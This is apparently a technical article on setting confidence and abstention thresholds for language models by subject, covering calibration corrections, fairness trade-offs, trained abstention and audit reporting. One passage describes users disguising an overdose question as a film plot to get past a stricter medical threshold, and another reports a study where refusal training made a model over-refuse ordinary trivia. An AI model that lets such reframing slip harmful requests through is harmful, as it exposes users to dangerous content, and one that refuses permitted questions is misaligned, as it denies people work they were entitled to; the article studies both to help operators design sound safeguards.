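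Suppose a model has an 80% chance of correctly answering each of two questions, one about a drug dose and one about a film. A correct answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer loses 9 points on the dose question and 1 point on the film question. On average, answering the dose question loses 1.0 point and answering the film question gains 0.6. With a single threshold, the model answers either both questions, for an average net loss of 0.4, or neither, for zero. With separate thresholds, it can answer only the film question and gain 0.6 on average.

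A question's subject is only a rough guide to how much harm a wrong answer could do. A question about the history of anaesthesia belongs to medicine, but a wrong answer is unlikely to harm a patient. An operator who knows how people will use the answers should set the threshold according to that use.

Domain thresholds can also differ by accident. Yang and colleagues train models to decide whether to solve a problem or pass it to a stronger system, using their any-of-five rule for maths and three-of-five rule for science. A model with a 13% chance of success per attempt has about an even chance of getting at least one of five right, but it needs a 50% chance per attempt to have an even chance of getting at least three right. The rules therefore teach the model to attempt maths problems at 13% and science questions only at 50%. This difference is meant to guard against lucky guesses and is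 unrelated to how harmful mistakes are in each domain.

### Promising the same maximum error rate everywhere

One threshold on calibrated scores can leave very different error rates in two domains. Suppose the penalty for a wrong answer is 2, so the break-even probability is two-thirds, and a perfectly calibrated model gets 100 questions in each of two subjects:

| Subject | Questions and chance of being right |
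|---|---|
| Law | 20 at 90%, 40 at 72%, 40 at 50% |
| History | 90 at 99%, 10 at 60% |

With one threshold at two-thirds, the model answers 60 law questions, 22% of them wrongly, and 90 history questions, 1% of them wrongly. Over both subjects, 9.4% of its answers are wrong. This would satisfy an operator's promise of at most 10% errors overall, but not the same promise for law alone.

| Policy | Law answered (wrong) | History answered (wrong) | Total score |
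|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold at two-thirds | 60 (22%) | 90 (1%) | 107.7 |
| Law threshold raised to 0.9 | 20 (10%) | 90 (1%) | 101.3 |
| As many answers as 10% in each subject allows | 20 (10%) | 100 (4.9%) | 99.3 |

Raising the law threshold keeps the promise but lowers the score by 6.4 points. The model stops giving 40 answers, about 29 of which would have been right. This may be worthwhile if lawyers need to rely on the answers they get, but Chow's rule can't justify it, because the promise is a requirement added on top of the penalties.

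The last row shows a mistake that such a promise can cause. The model makes so few errors in history that it could answer every question and keep its error rate well under 10%. But it has only a 60% chance of getting each of the ten extra questions right, so answering them loses 2 points. An operator should treat the promised rate as a ceiling and keep the break-even threshold wherever it is stricter.

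*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* describes a method for guaranteeing a maximum error rate from limited data. For each group of questions, the method chooses the most permissive threshold at which a statistical upper bound on the error rate stays within the limit. It arranges the groups in a tree, from all questions down to a single difficulty level within a domain, and tries the most specific group first. If that group has no valid threshold, or the question does not meet it, the method tries the next broader group.

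In the paper's tests, a single threshold exceeded the error limit in up to 47% of trials when the mix of groups changed. On the ARC science questions, the tree of thresholds exceeded it in none of 500 trials for two of the three models, but the share of questions answered was 22 to 37 percentage points lower. On the harder MMLU-Pro questions, the models either abstained on everything or still exceeded the limit slightly. The benefit on ARC came from grouping questions by difficulty. The paper treats ARC as one domain, so this result isn't evidence for setting thresholds by subject.

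Falling back to a broader group's threshold also weakens the guarantee for each domain. A law question that fails the law threshold can still get an answer if it passes the general one. The general threshold controls errors across all the questions that reach it, so the error rate could be higher for law than for the group as a whole. An operator who needs a strict guarantee for law should have the system abstain when a question fails the law threshold.

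### Why unequal abstention rates aren't bias in themselves

In the same example, the model declines 40% of law questions and 10% of history questions. It applies the same standard to both, but there are more law questions it would probably get wrong, so the difference is not a bias against law.

Researchers on algorithmic fairness have studied the choice between one threshold and several for decisions about people. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) studied algorithms that help judges decide whom to detain before trial. They prove that, if every detention is given the same weight, a single risk threshold gives the best balance between preventing violent crime and detaining people. Equalizing detention rates across racial groups generally requires different thresholds for different groups. So does equalizing *false positive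 rates*, the share of people detained among those who wouldn't have committed a violent crime.

*Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) gives a medical example. If doctors screen everyone whose risk of diabetes exceeds 1.5%, they screen 76% of White patients, 88% of Black patients, 90% of Hispanic patients and 93% of Asian patients. To equalise these rates, they would have to screen some White patients while skipping some Asian patients at higher risk.

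Equalising abstention rates does the same kind of harm. To answer 75% of the questions in both subjects, the calibrated model would have to answer 15 more law questions at 50% confidence and decline 15 history questions at 99% confidence. It would lose about 22 of its 107.7 points, and users of both subjects would be worse off.

Equal error rates are no better as a test. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, consider three requirements, which for answers from a model would be these:

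- Confidence matches accuracy within each domain.
- Right answers get the same average confidence in both domains.
- Wrong answers get the same average confidence in both domains.

They prove that all three can hold only if accuracy is the same in both domains or the model can tell with certainty which answers are right. Even approximate versions of the requirements conflict unless one of those conditions nearly holds. For example, a model might be right on 60% of law questions and 90% of history questions, and give those figures as its confidence in each answer. It is calibrated, but its right answers get 60% confidence in law and 90% in history. Making those averages equal would require miscalibrated confidence in at least one subject.

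Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derives the conflict for a system with a threshold. Let A be the model's accuracy over all questions, P the share of its given answers that are right, and W the share of its right answers that the system withholds. The share of its wrong answers that reach users is then

$$F = \frac{A}{1-A}\cdot\frac{1-P}{P}\cdot(1-W).$$

Suppose a system withholds 20% of its right answers in both a hard and an easy subject, and 90% of the answers it gives in each are right. If its accuracy before withholding is 60% in the hard subject and 80% in the easy one, 13% of the wrong answers get through in the hard subject and 36% in the easy one. This gap follows from the difference in accuracy, though it can look as if the system checks the easy subject less carefully.

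An auditor should look at questions close to the threshold rather than at averages over all answers, which include many that are far above it. In the earlier audit example, the model seemed, on questions near the threshold, to answer too readily in law and decline too readily in history. Its coverage in the two subjects couldn't have shown this.

An operator may owe equal treatment to the people who ask about different subjects, though not to the subjects themselves. If the questions a model declines come mostly from speakers of one language or patients with one disease, the operator might decide to serve those people better. Making the model more accurate on their questions would help them more than lowering the threshold and giving them worse answers.

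### When a higher threshold widens the gap

Raising the threshold everywhere because one domain has too many errors can help most in the domains that need it least, as Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*. They tested image and text classifiers on five datasets that include groups for which a usually reliable clue is misleading. In one dataset, most X-rays of patients with fluid around the lung also show a chest tube, so a classifier may miss the fluid in patients without a tube.

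On MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the threshold was raised until the classifier answered only half of the questions. Accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next-worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 to 20 points. On CelebA, where the task was to identify hair colour in photographs, the worst group's accuracy fell as the threshold rose.

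Jones and colleagues explain this with a classifier's *margin*, which is its confidence, counted as positive when it is right and negative when it is wrong. They prove that, for a broad family of symmetric margin distributions, raising the threshold increases a group's accuracy if it starts above 50% and reduces it if it starts below. In a group that starts below 50%, the confident answers are more likely to be wrong than the others.

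A separate, higher threshold wouldn't help such a group. The operator would have to abstain on every input from the group or improve the model. When Jones and colleagues trained classifiers to minimise the loss in the worst group, accuracy became more similar across groups, and raising the threshold then helped all of them. This training requires group labels.

These groups are probably worse than typical subjects, because the researchers chose datasets where earlier work had found misleading clues. The groups also depend partly on the correct answer, which a system doesn't know when it decides whether to abstain. A question's subject is usually easier to identify.

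### The case for one threshold

Identifying the subject still takes a classifier or a person, and both make mistakes. A question about suing a hospital could count as law or medicine. In the maths and history model, suppose a share e of the questions from each subject gets the wrong label, and the system answers only those labelled history. On 100 questions from each subject, with a penalty of 3, it scores

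$$80(1-e) - 40e = 80 - 120e,$$

which beats the 40 points for answering everything only if e is below one-third. With a penalty of 9, the score is 50 − 300e, which beats declining everything only if e is below one-sixth. Separate thresholds therefore need more reliable labels when mistakes are more costly.

Sparse data is a bigger obstacle in most audits. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 10% of a system's answers in one domain are wrong, an auditor needs at least 29 answers with no errors. Five errors in 100 answers would not quite meet this standard. Showing the same for 20 domains at once, with a Bonferroni correction, requires at least 57 error-free answers in each. With less data, an operator could set a domain's threshold too low because the model happened to answer a few questions correctly.

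Users and product teams can also game subject labels. If the threshold is 0.5 for film trivia and 0.9 for medicine, a user can present a question about an overdose as part of a film plot. A product team that wants fewer abstentions can classify its questions under a subject with a lower threshold. Using one threshold removes this incentive and gives the operator less to test whenever the model changes.

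Separate thresholds also need a program outside the model to apply them, since stating a threshold in the prompt has little effect on many models. Moving the abstention decision outside the model doesn't seem to make it worse. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* compared models trained to abstain with models trained only for accuracy, whose answers then had to pass a separate confidence filter. When both answered the same share of questions, the filtered models' error rate was on average 1.5 percentage points lower than that of TruthRL, the best of the three abstention-training methods. The advantage is modest, since the filtered models did better in only 17 of 27 comparisons with TruthRL, but an operator can change the filter's threshold without retraining.

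For most systems, the best starting point is one threshold on scores recalibrated by domain, with small domains pooled. An operator should add a separate threshold for a domain where the harm from wrong answers or needless abstentions clearly differs, or where it has promised users a certain level of performance. Separate thresholds on raw scores are necessary only if the operator can't recalibrate them.

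### Scoring a model over every threshold

An auditor often doesn't know which threshold users will choose. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, propose a score for this situation, the Behavioral Alignment Score. For a threshold t, a right answer earns 1, a wrong one loses t/(1 − t), and an abstention earns 0. The system answers whenever its stated confidence s is at least t. Averaging over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives

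$$U = \begin{cases} s & \text{if the answer is right,} \\ s + \ln(1-s) & \text{if it is wrong.} \end{cases}$$

The BAS is the mean of U over all questions. An answer at 80% confidence scores 0.80 if right and −0.81 if wrong. At 99%, a wrong answer scores −3.6. Wu and colleagues prove that a model scores highest on average by stating its true chance of being right.

BAS penalizes over-claiming more than under-claiming. If the true chance of being correct is 80%, stating 95% instead lowers the average score by 0.127 points, while stating 65% lowers it by only 0.038. A model that is perfectly calibrated or only under-claims can't have an expected score below zero, so a clearly negative BAS in a domain is evidence of over-claiming there. Someone who trusted the model's stated confidence in that domain would do worse, averaged over all thresholds, than by declining everything.

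Wu and colleagues tested 12 models on three kinds of question. All 12 had negative scores on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, while the large models had positive scores on medical exam questions. On competition maths, GPT-4o was right 11.7% of the time and scored −5.06, about what it would get by stating 99.9% confidence on every answer. GPT-oss, an open OpenAI model, was right 75.0% of the time and scored +0.57.

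BAS still needs a breakdown by domain. On an even mix of questions, the maths and history model scores 0.48, exactly the same as a calibrated model that is right on 80% of questions in both subjects. Recalibrating it by subject raises the score to 0.54. A calibrated model can also get a low positive score simply because its accuracy is low, so BAS doesn't replace the signed error.

Weighting every threshold t equally puts only a tenth of the weight on penalties above 9, which may be too little for a hospital. Wu and colleagues allow other weights for such cases. The score is minus infinity for a wrong answer at 100% confidence, so the auditor has to cap confidence below 100%. Such an answer then loses 3.6 points with a cap of 99% and 5.9 with a cap of 99.9%, so an auditor who compares two models has to use the same cap for both.

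### Why refusals need a different rule

All of these thresholds apply to the chance that an answer is right. A safety refusal depends instead on the chance that the request serves a harmful purpose and on how much harm an answer would do. A correct answer to a dangerous question can do more harm than a wrong one, so high confidence is no reason to give it. For example, a model that followed the break-even rule for accuracy would explain how to make a pathogen more contagious if it were 95% sure of the answer.

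A system should therefore decide whether a request is allowed separately from whether it is confident enough to answer. It can check the request against its policy first, then compare its confidence with the threshold if the policy allows an answer. Lowering the confidence threshold won't undo a safety classifier's blocks and will only release more doubtful answers.

The threshold for refusing can reasonably differ between subjects, because the possible harm from answering varies far more between subjects such as virology and medieval history than the consequences of an ordinary mistake do. Capability denials require neither a refusal threshold nor an abstention threshold. When a model wrongly says it can't draw, the remedy is to give it accurate information about its abilities.

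## Correcting the model by domain and checking the correction

The remedy depends on what the audit found and on how much of the system the operator can change. If the confidence scores are wrong, anyone who can see them and grade a sample of answers can correct them without changing the model. If the scores are right but the model answers or declines too readily, a different threshold is enough. Changing the model's own behaviour requires access to its weights.

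### A separate correction for each domain

*Histogram binning* replaces each confidence level with the accuracy observed at that level. The model in the earlier audit example states only 95%, 80% or 60%, so its corrections fit in a small table:

| Stated confidence | All domains together | Law | Chemistry | History | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 88.6% | 85.0% | 90.0% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
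| 80% | 74.3% | 66.7% | 77.5% | 85.7% | 70.0% |
| 60% | 66.5% | 56.7% | 55.0% | 82.5% | 55.0% |

An operator who did not correct by subject would apply the "all domains" column to every subject. That would remove the overall signed error of +3.6 points and reduce the error in law from +10.0 to +5.8. But the error in history would grow from −9.2 to −11.3, because the correction would lower average confidence in history, which was already too low.

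The domain corrections also lead to better decisions. With a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer, the uncorrected model scores 264 points over the 1,000 questions. The pooled correction lowers every 80% confidence rating to just below the 0.75 threshold, so the model declines all those questions and scores 272. With domain corrections, it declines them only in law and medicine, starts answering the history questions it had rated at 60%, and scores 334. These scores come from the same questions used to fit the corrections, so the gain on new questions would probably be smaller.

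*Temperature scaling* needs only one fitted number per domain. For a stated percentage, the operator converts confidence p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), divides by a constant T, and converts back. A T of 1.7 works well in law, where it turns 95%, 80% and 60% into 85%, 69% and 56%. No T works in history. Raising 60% to 83% takes a T of about 0.26, which would also raise 80% to more than 99%. Temperature scaling can only pull scores towards 50% or push them away from it. A second constant fixes this by allowing a shift:

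$$\text{corrected log-odds} = \alpha + \beta \times \text{log-odds}$$

With α = 1.2 and β = 0.6, the history scores become 95%, 88% and 81%, close to the observed accuracies.

Recalibration can improve the ranking of answers across subjects, since a history answer stated at 60% now ranks above a law answer stated at 80%. It can't improve the ranking within a subject here.

### Predicting a correction from unlabelled questions

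Grading enough answers in every domain takes a lot of work. Li and colleagues' few-shot method needs no graded answers from the new domain. A small language model takes 20 questions from that domain and predicts a *precision curve*, which gives, for each of ten confidence thresholds, the share of answers above the threshold that will be right.

To train the small model, the researchers made 20,000 artificial domains by mixing graded questions from many domains in random proportions, such as 80% biology and 20% history. They calculated the true curve for each mixture and trained the model to predict it from a sample of the questions. The training penalised overestimates of accuracy five times as heavily as underestimates, because an overestimate makes a system answer when it should abstain.

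An operator can read a threshold off the curve, or use two points on it to calculate the accuracy of the answers between them. Suppose the curve predicts that 85% of the 100 answers above 0.7 are right, and 95% of the 60 answers above 0.9. Then 85 answers in the larger group and 57 in the smaller should be right, which leaves 28 right answers among the 40 between 0.7 and 0.9, or 70%.

These are the average calibration errors on new mixtures for two older models, on MMLU and on XNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another:

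| Correction | PaLM 2-Large, MMLU | LLaMA-65B, MMLU | PaLM 2-Large, XNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.063 | 0.109 | 0.059 |
| One temperature for all domains | 0.063 | 0.099 | 0.057 |
| Temperature fitted on 20 graded answers | 0.079 | 0.120 | 0.094 |
| Few-shot prediction | 0.053 | 0.074 | 0.045 |
| True curve for the mixture | 0.009 | 0.016 | 0.011 |

The improvement is modest. PaLM had a lower error without the correction on 38% of the MMLU mixtures. The method did better at choosing thresholds. When the target was for 90% of PaLM's answers on MMLU to be right, the predicted threshold met it in 85% of mixtures, compared with 64% for a threshold based on all domains together.

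The MMLU tests used new mixtures of subjects that were already in the training data. Only XNLI had a test on domains left out of training, where the success rate at the same target was 74%, compared with 63% for the pooled threshold. Those domains were combinations of genre and language within one task, so the result provides little evidence about whether the method would work on, for example, a company's questions about its own contracts.

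### When domains overlap

In *Cost-Effective Hallucination Detection for LLMs*, Valentin, Fu and colleagues (2024) point out that correcting each group of questions separately assumes that no question belongs to two groups. But a question about suing a hospital belongs to both law and medicine. If the law correction gives it 67% and the medicine correction gives it 80%, the operator has no rule for choosing between them.

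The multicalibration algorithm, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, handles overlaps by making one small correction at a time:

1. Round every confidence score to a fixed grid, such as whole percentages.
2. For each group and confidence level, take accuracy minus confidence, square it, and multiply by the share of all answers that fall there.
3. Find the group and level with the largest result, and shift those scores to the accuracy observed there.
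4. Repeat with the new scores until every remaining error is below a chosen tolerance.

Suppose a model gives 250 answers, all at 80% confidence. It gets 70 of 100 purely legal questions right, 90 of 100 purely medical ones, and 30 of 50 on medical law. If medical law counts toward both domains, the model is right on 67% of legal questions and 80% of medical ones, so it looks perfectly calibrated on medicine.

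| Round | Scores shifted | Size of the error | Law only | Medicine only | Medical law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | Law at 80% | 0.0107 | 67% | 80% | 67% |
| 2 | Medicine at 80% | 0.0040 | 67% | 90% | 67% |
| 3 | Medicine at 67% | 0.0010 | 67% | 90% | 60% |
| 4 | Law at 67% | 0.0004 | 70% | 90% | 60% |

After four rounds, confidence is correct for all three kinds of question, although the algorithm never had a group for medical law. With a tolerance of 0.002, the algorithm would have stopped after round 2 and left confidence on medical law 7 points too high. The operator corrects the confidence of a new answer by applying the same shifts in the same order.

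Apart from small rounding effects, each shift lowers the *Brier score*, so the loop has to end. The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The improvement is guaranteed only on the data used for fitting.

The first to use the algorithm on language models were Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*. They tested four open models, and formed groups by clustering similar questions or by having a model answer yes-or-no questions about each prompt, such as whether it concerns mathematics. These are some of the squared calibration errors by MMLU topic, averaged over the models:

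| Topic | No correction | One linear correction for everything | Basic multicalibration | Improved multicalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 0.126 | 0.010 | 0.042 | 0.009 |
| Ethics | 0.178 | 0.021 | 0.075 | 0.019 |
| Medicine | 0.062 | 0.007 | 0.020 | 0.006 |
| Security | 0.149 | 0.038 | 0.085 | 0.024 |
| Religion | 0.089 | 0.068 | 0.081 | 0.064 |
| Miscellaneous | 0.026 | 0.032 | 0.020 | 0.030 |

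The square root of law's squared error fell from about 36 points to 9. A single correction with two constants, fitted without any groups, achieved almost all of that reduction. Improved multicalibration beat it on all 16 topics, usually by very little. The models probably erred in the same direction on most topics, and a pooled correction can fix that kind of error but not opposite errors like those in law and history above.

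The basic algorithm overfits badly because it estimates accuracy from smaller and smaller sets of answers and treats chance variation in those sets as error to correct. On all six question sets in the study, its Brier score on new questions was worse than that of histogram binning with no groups. Detommaso and colleagues' version adjusts the confidence of all answers above or below a given level, not just those at exactly that level. It fits a line instead of applying a constant shift, and it stops when the Brier score on separate questions no longer improves or when the next set of answers is too small.

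### Adding groups based on the model's reasoning

Correcting confidence by topic can still leave opposite errors within a topic. In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, the researchers corrected Qwen3-8B's confidence by topic, then looked at computer-security answers with corrected scores between 70% and 80%. Overall, 74.7% of these answers were right, which is consistent with their scores. But only 50.0% were right when the model's written reasoning had seriously considered several answers, compared with 90.6% of the rest, even though the two groups had nearly the same confidence.

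The study therefore added ten groups based on questions about the reasoning, such as whether it expresses uncertainty, corrects an earlier step or checks a calculation. Another model, Gemma 4 31B, answered these questions for every reply. These are the Brier scores on held-out questions:

| Groups used | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
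| None (pooled histogram binning) | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Topics | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Topics and reasoning | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |
| Reduction from adding reasoning | 11.3% | 15.0% | 12.4% | 4.5% |

On MMLU, pooled binning did barely better than a system that ignores the model's confidence. The model was right 83% of the time, and assigning 83% confidence to every answer would score 0.139.

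Adding reasoning groups barely changed calibration by topic, so the gain came mostly from telling right answers from wrong ones within topics. Topic groups helped most on the worst-calibrated topics. On PopQA, a set of questions, many about obscure facts, they cut the worst topic's squared error from 0.436 to 0.090.

This method needs the full written reasoning and an extra model call for each answer. Counting words such as "perhaps" and measuring the length of the reasoning need no extra call, but gave smaller gains of about 1% to 9%.

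### Training a model to judge its own ability

A developer with access to the weights can train the model to decide before answering whether to attempt a question or pass it to a stronger system. Yang and colleagues trained six models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters this way. They used their five-sample rules to label each question as solvable or not, then compared several ways of teaching the model to predict the label.

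In *label-only fine-tuning*, the model learns to output the label and nothing else. Other versions add an explanation, written by the model itself or by a stronger one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own reasoning and a decision, and earns +1 if the decision matches the label and −1 if it doesn't. These are the results for Qwen3-4B:

| Training | Decision quality, maths | Solving ability kept, maths | Decision quality, science | Solving ability kept, science |
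|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 100% | 0.42 | 100% |
| Labels only | 0.41 | 13% | 0.31 | 21% |
| Own explanation, then label | 0.65 | 95% | 0.60 | 87% |
| Stronger model's explanation, then label | 0.64 | 96% | 0.64 | 88% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.80 | 101% | 0.64 | 102% |

Decision quality here is measured by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to the questions a model should attempt and those it should pass on, so a model can't score well by attempting everything. Across the six models, reinforcement learning kept 100.8% of solving ability in maths and 102.0% in science, while label-only training kept 33.7% in maths and 19.9% in science.

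Label-only training can also cause miscalibration, because the labels record what the model could answer before training. A model that has learned those labels well will keep claiming it can answer the same questions even as it loses the ability to solve them. The researchers therefore retested each trained model's abilities before judging its decisions.

Much of the damage can be avoided without reinforcement learning. On maths, mixing ordinary problems into the fine-tuning let Qwen3-4B keep all of its solving ability, with a decision quality of 0.75, compared with 0.85 for reinforcement learning. But for Qwen3-14B in science, reinforcement learning scored 0.57, below the 0.61 from training on the model's own explanations.

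The learned judgement carried over unevenly to other subjects. Qwen3-4B scored 0.78 on maths after training only on science, but 0.51 on science after training only on maths. Both versions improved on Python problems, from 0.41 to 0.57 with maths training and 0.63 with science training.

In a test of practical value, a model with 235 billion parameters answered the maths problems that Qwen3-4B declined to attempt. Overall accuracy rose from 69% to 80%, compared with 86% when the larger model answered every problem. Giving the larger model the same number of randomly chosen problems resulted in about 72%.

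The reward treats the two kinds of mistake as equally bad, so a trained model has a fixed trade-off between them. An operator who later decides that errors in medicine are nine times as bad can't adjust the trade-off by changing a setting.

### Trained abstention or an outside filter

An operator can change that setting if the decision to abstain is made outside the model. Two comparisons from October 2026 suggest that this arrangement loses little accuracy.

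*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* shows how a trained model can look better at abstaining when it is really better at answering. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong, and its developer wants it to answer only 60. After training, it declines 40 questions, 30 of which it used to get wrong, and it also fixes a net 3 mistakes among the rest. That leaves 7 wrong answers out of 60, or 11.7%. In general, if r₀ is the original error rate and c is coverage,

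$$\text{risk} = \frac{r_0}{c} - G_{\text{ans}} - \frac{1-c}{c}\,G_{\text{dis}}.$$

Here $G_{\text{ans}}$ is the net number of mistakes fixed per answer given (3/60), and $G_{\text{dis}}$ is the share of declined questions that the original model got wrong (30/40).

The paper applied this to TruthRL, which uses reinforcement learning to teach abstention. Of the questions TruthRL declined, the original model had got 84.3% wrong. At the same coverage, an outside filter based on semantic entropy did about as well (84.6%), but one based on plain token probabilities did much worse (59.5%). TruthRL's remaining advantage came from better answers, which lowered risk by about 5 points. Developers can get that benefit from ordinary training for accuracy and still use a filter, as the paper's own method does.

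*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* compared similar options, including the selector described earlier. That selector is a lightly retrained copy of Qwen3-14B, which learned from 8,000 graded answers. On TriviaQA, the scoring gave 1 − t points for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and nothing for an abstention, where t is the threshold:

| Method | Average score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Best of four versions trained to abstain | 0.009 | |
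| Filter on the model's recalibrated P(True) | 0.024 | 0.779 |
| Same filter, refitted with the 8,000 graded answers | 0.024 | 0.779 |
| Learned selector | 0.042 | 0.852 |

Recalibrating the old score with the extra graded answers didn't help, because recalibration left the ranking unchanged. The answers helped only when the selector could use them to learn something new about the questions and answers. The selector also took much less time to train, with three runs taking 1.9 hours against 23.7 hours for twelve reinforcement learning runs. Those runs had different budgets and varied a lot, so the study doesn't show that trained abstention is worse in general.

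Since the selector sees only the question and the proposed answer, an operator could probably build one for a closed model too.

### A separate setting for each kind of refusal

Refusals can also have adjustable thresholds. In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B to begin each reply with a hidden marker for either an ordinary answer or one of five kinds of refusal. These cover requests that are unsafe, incomplete, unsupported, "indeterminate" (having no definite answer) or "humanising" (treating the model as a person). Most of these are closer to abstentions than to policy refusals.

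The model assigns a probability to each marker before it writes the reply, so an operator can make it refuse more or less often by changing the threshold for one marker. Jain and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.1 for the two kinds of request that the model most often failed to refuse:

| Setting | Humanising requests refused | Indeterminate requests refused | Similar but acceptable requests refused |
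|---|---|---|---|
| Five markers, normal use | 85.2% | 85.6% | 11.6% |
| Threshold of 0.1 for those two kinds | 90.1% | 93.6% | 11.9% |
| One marker for all refusals, threshold of 0.1 | 93.8% | 88.5% | 22.8% |

Separate markers caught more of the requests that should be refused with almost no extra mistakes, while a single marker led to about twice as many wrong refusals. The researchers chose the thresholds on the same requests they used for this test, so the results are somewhat better than they would be on new requests. The marker also doesn't fully control the reply, since 46 of the 323 replies that began with the answer marker were refusals.

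A developer could train markers for subjects such as virology and toxicology in the same way, though this study didn't test that. It did find that a model trained only on refusals of questions about dates and recent events also refused about 15% of ordinary trivia questions, up from almost none. Adding an equal number of similar questions with good answers prevented the increase. Pairing each hazardous training example with a harmless one that looks like it might also help a model that refuses harmless biology questions.

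### Testing a correction on new questions

An operator should test a per-domain correction on questions not used to fit it, and compare it with both the uncorrected model and a pooled correction. If the pooled correction does as well as the per-domain one in every domain, it is the better choice because it has fewer parts that can fail.

A correction that changes only the scores does not change which answers are right, so a domain's signed error changes by the same amount as its mean confidence. The remaining error still needs a margin, calculated as in the original audit.

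After retraining a model, the operator should also require it to answer every question in a test, because more frequent abstention can mask a loss of ability. The operator should repeat the safety refusal tests too, since training a model to decline in one kind of case can affect whether it declines in others.

### How corrections fail

The most damaging failure is to apply a correction to questions unlike those that fitted it. The reasoning study fitted corrections on each of its four question sets and tested them on the others. These are the Brier scores on MMLU, where the uncorrected model scored 0.233:

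| Correction fitted on | Pooled binning | Topic groups | Reasoning groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.137 | 0.127 | 0.113 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.142 | 0.142 | 0.118 |
| TriviaQA | 0.195 | 0.185 | 0.128 |
| PopQA | 0.439 | 0.432 | 0.240 |

The model was right on 21% of PopQA questions and 83% of MMLU questions, so a correction fitted on PopQA turned moderate over-claiming on MMLU into extreme under-claiming. Moon's attempt to transfer a correction from TriviaQA to PopQA also failed. Corrections based on reasoning groups transferred much better than those based on topic groups, probably because signs of doubt in the reasoning mean much the same thing in any subject. Even so, the reasoning-based correction fitted on PopQA was slightly worse than no correction.

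Misrouted questions get the wrong domain's correction, and enough of them can cancel the benefit of treating domains separately, as the maths and history example showed. When the label is uncertain, the system can average the two corrected confidences, weighted by the probability of each domain. In the audit example, suppose a question with a stated confidence of 60% has a 70% chance of being about history and a 30% chance of being about law. Its corrected confidence is 0.7 × 82.5% + 0.3 × 56.7%, or 74.8%, so a system with a 75% threshold should abstain.

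Jain and colleagues also found misrouting. Turning off the marker for humanising requests had little effect because many of those requests, such as ones for stock tips, also fitted other categories, so the model refused them under a different marker.

*Small domains* produce corrections that mostly reflect chance. In the few-shot study, a temperature fitted on 20 graded answers gave a higher calibration error than no correction in all three tests. The medicine correction in the audit example is almost as unreliable. It makes the model decline questions it rates at 80%, because 21 of 30 were right. Two more right answers would have raised accuracy to 77% and reversed the decision. With so few answers, an operator should move the domain's correction most of the way towards the pooled one, as in partial pooling.

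*Model updates* can make any correction outdated. When Yang and colleagues applied an 8-billion-parameter model's decisions to its 1.7-billion-parameter relative, the pair classed about 11 points more of the questions as solvable than the smaller model could solve. Updating a single model can cause the same problem. In the comparison with TruthRL, training for accuracy often weakened the model's own confidence signals, though refitting the confidence estimator mostly restored its ability to pick out wrong answers. BioTIER's repeat runs showed that safeguards can change too. An operator should therefore keep a private set of test questions for each domain and run it after every announced update and at regular intervals in between.

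The questions in a domain can also change while the model stays the same. If a legal service starts to attract specialists, they will ask harder questions, and a correction fitted on simpler ones will leave the model overconfident.

### What a published audit should contain

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* is a good example of careful reporting. Its researchers fixed five main comparisons before testing, reported every training run, and had a person review 150 replies without seeing which method had produced them. The reviewer accepted 40 replies that the automatic grader had marked wrong, and the paper gives its main results with and without those changes. An audit by domain should include:

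- **System:** the model version, test dates, exact prompts, tools and method of measuring confidence.
- **Domains:** how the auditor chose them, and how many questions each has by difficulty, including unanswerable ones.
- **Confidence:** accuracy, mean confidence, signed error and AUROC for each domain, with margins and the number of wrong answers.
- **Decisions:** coverage, selective risk, accuracy on declined questions when the model must answer, and the penalties behind the break-even probability.
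- **Types of declining:** separate counts of abstentions, policy refusals and capability denials, with refusal rates for both harmless and hazardous requests.
- **Grading:** hand-checked samples from every domain, and the number of unreadable replies and missing confidence scores.
- **Comparisons:** every comparison the auditor made, including those left out of the main results, and the adjustment for their number.
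- **Corrections:** the data used for fitting, results on new questions beside those of a pooled correction, and any change in solving ability.
- **Expiry:** the updates or changes in use that would require a new audit.
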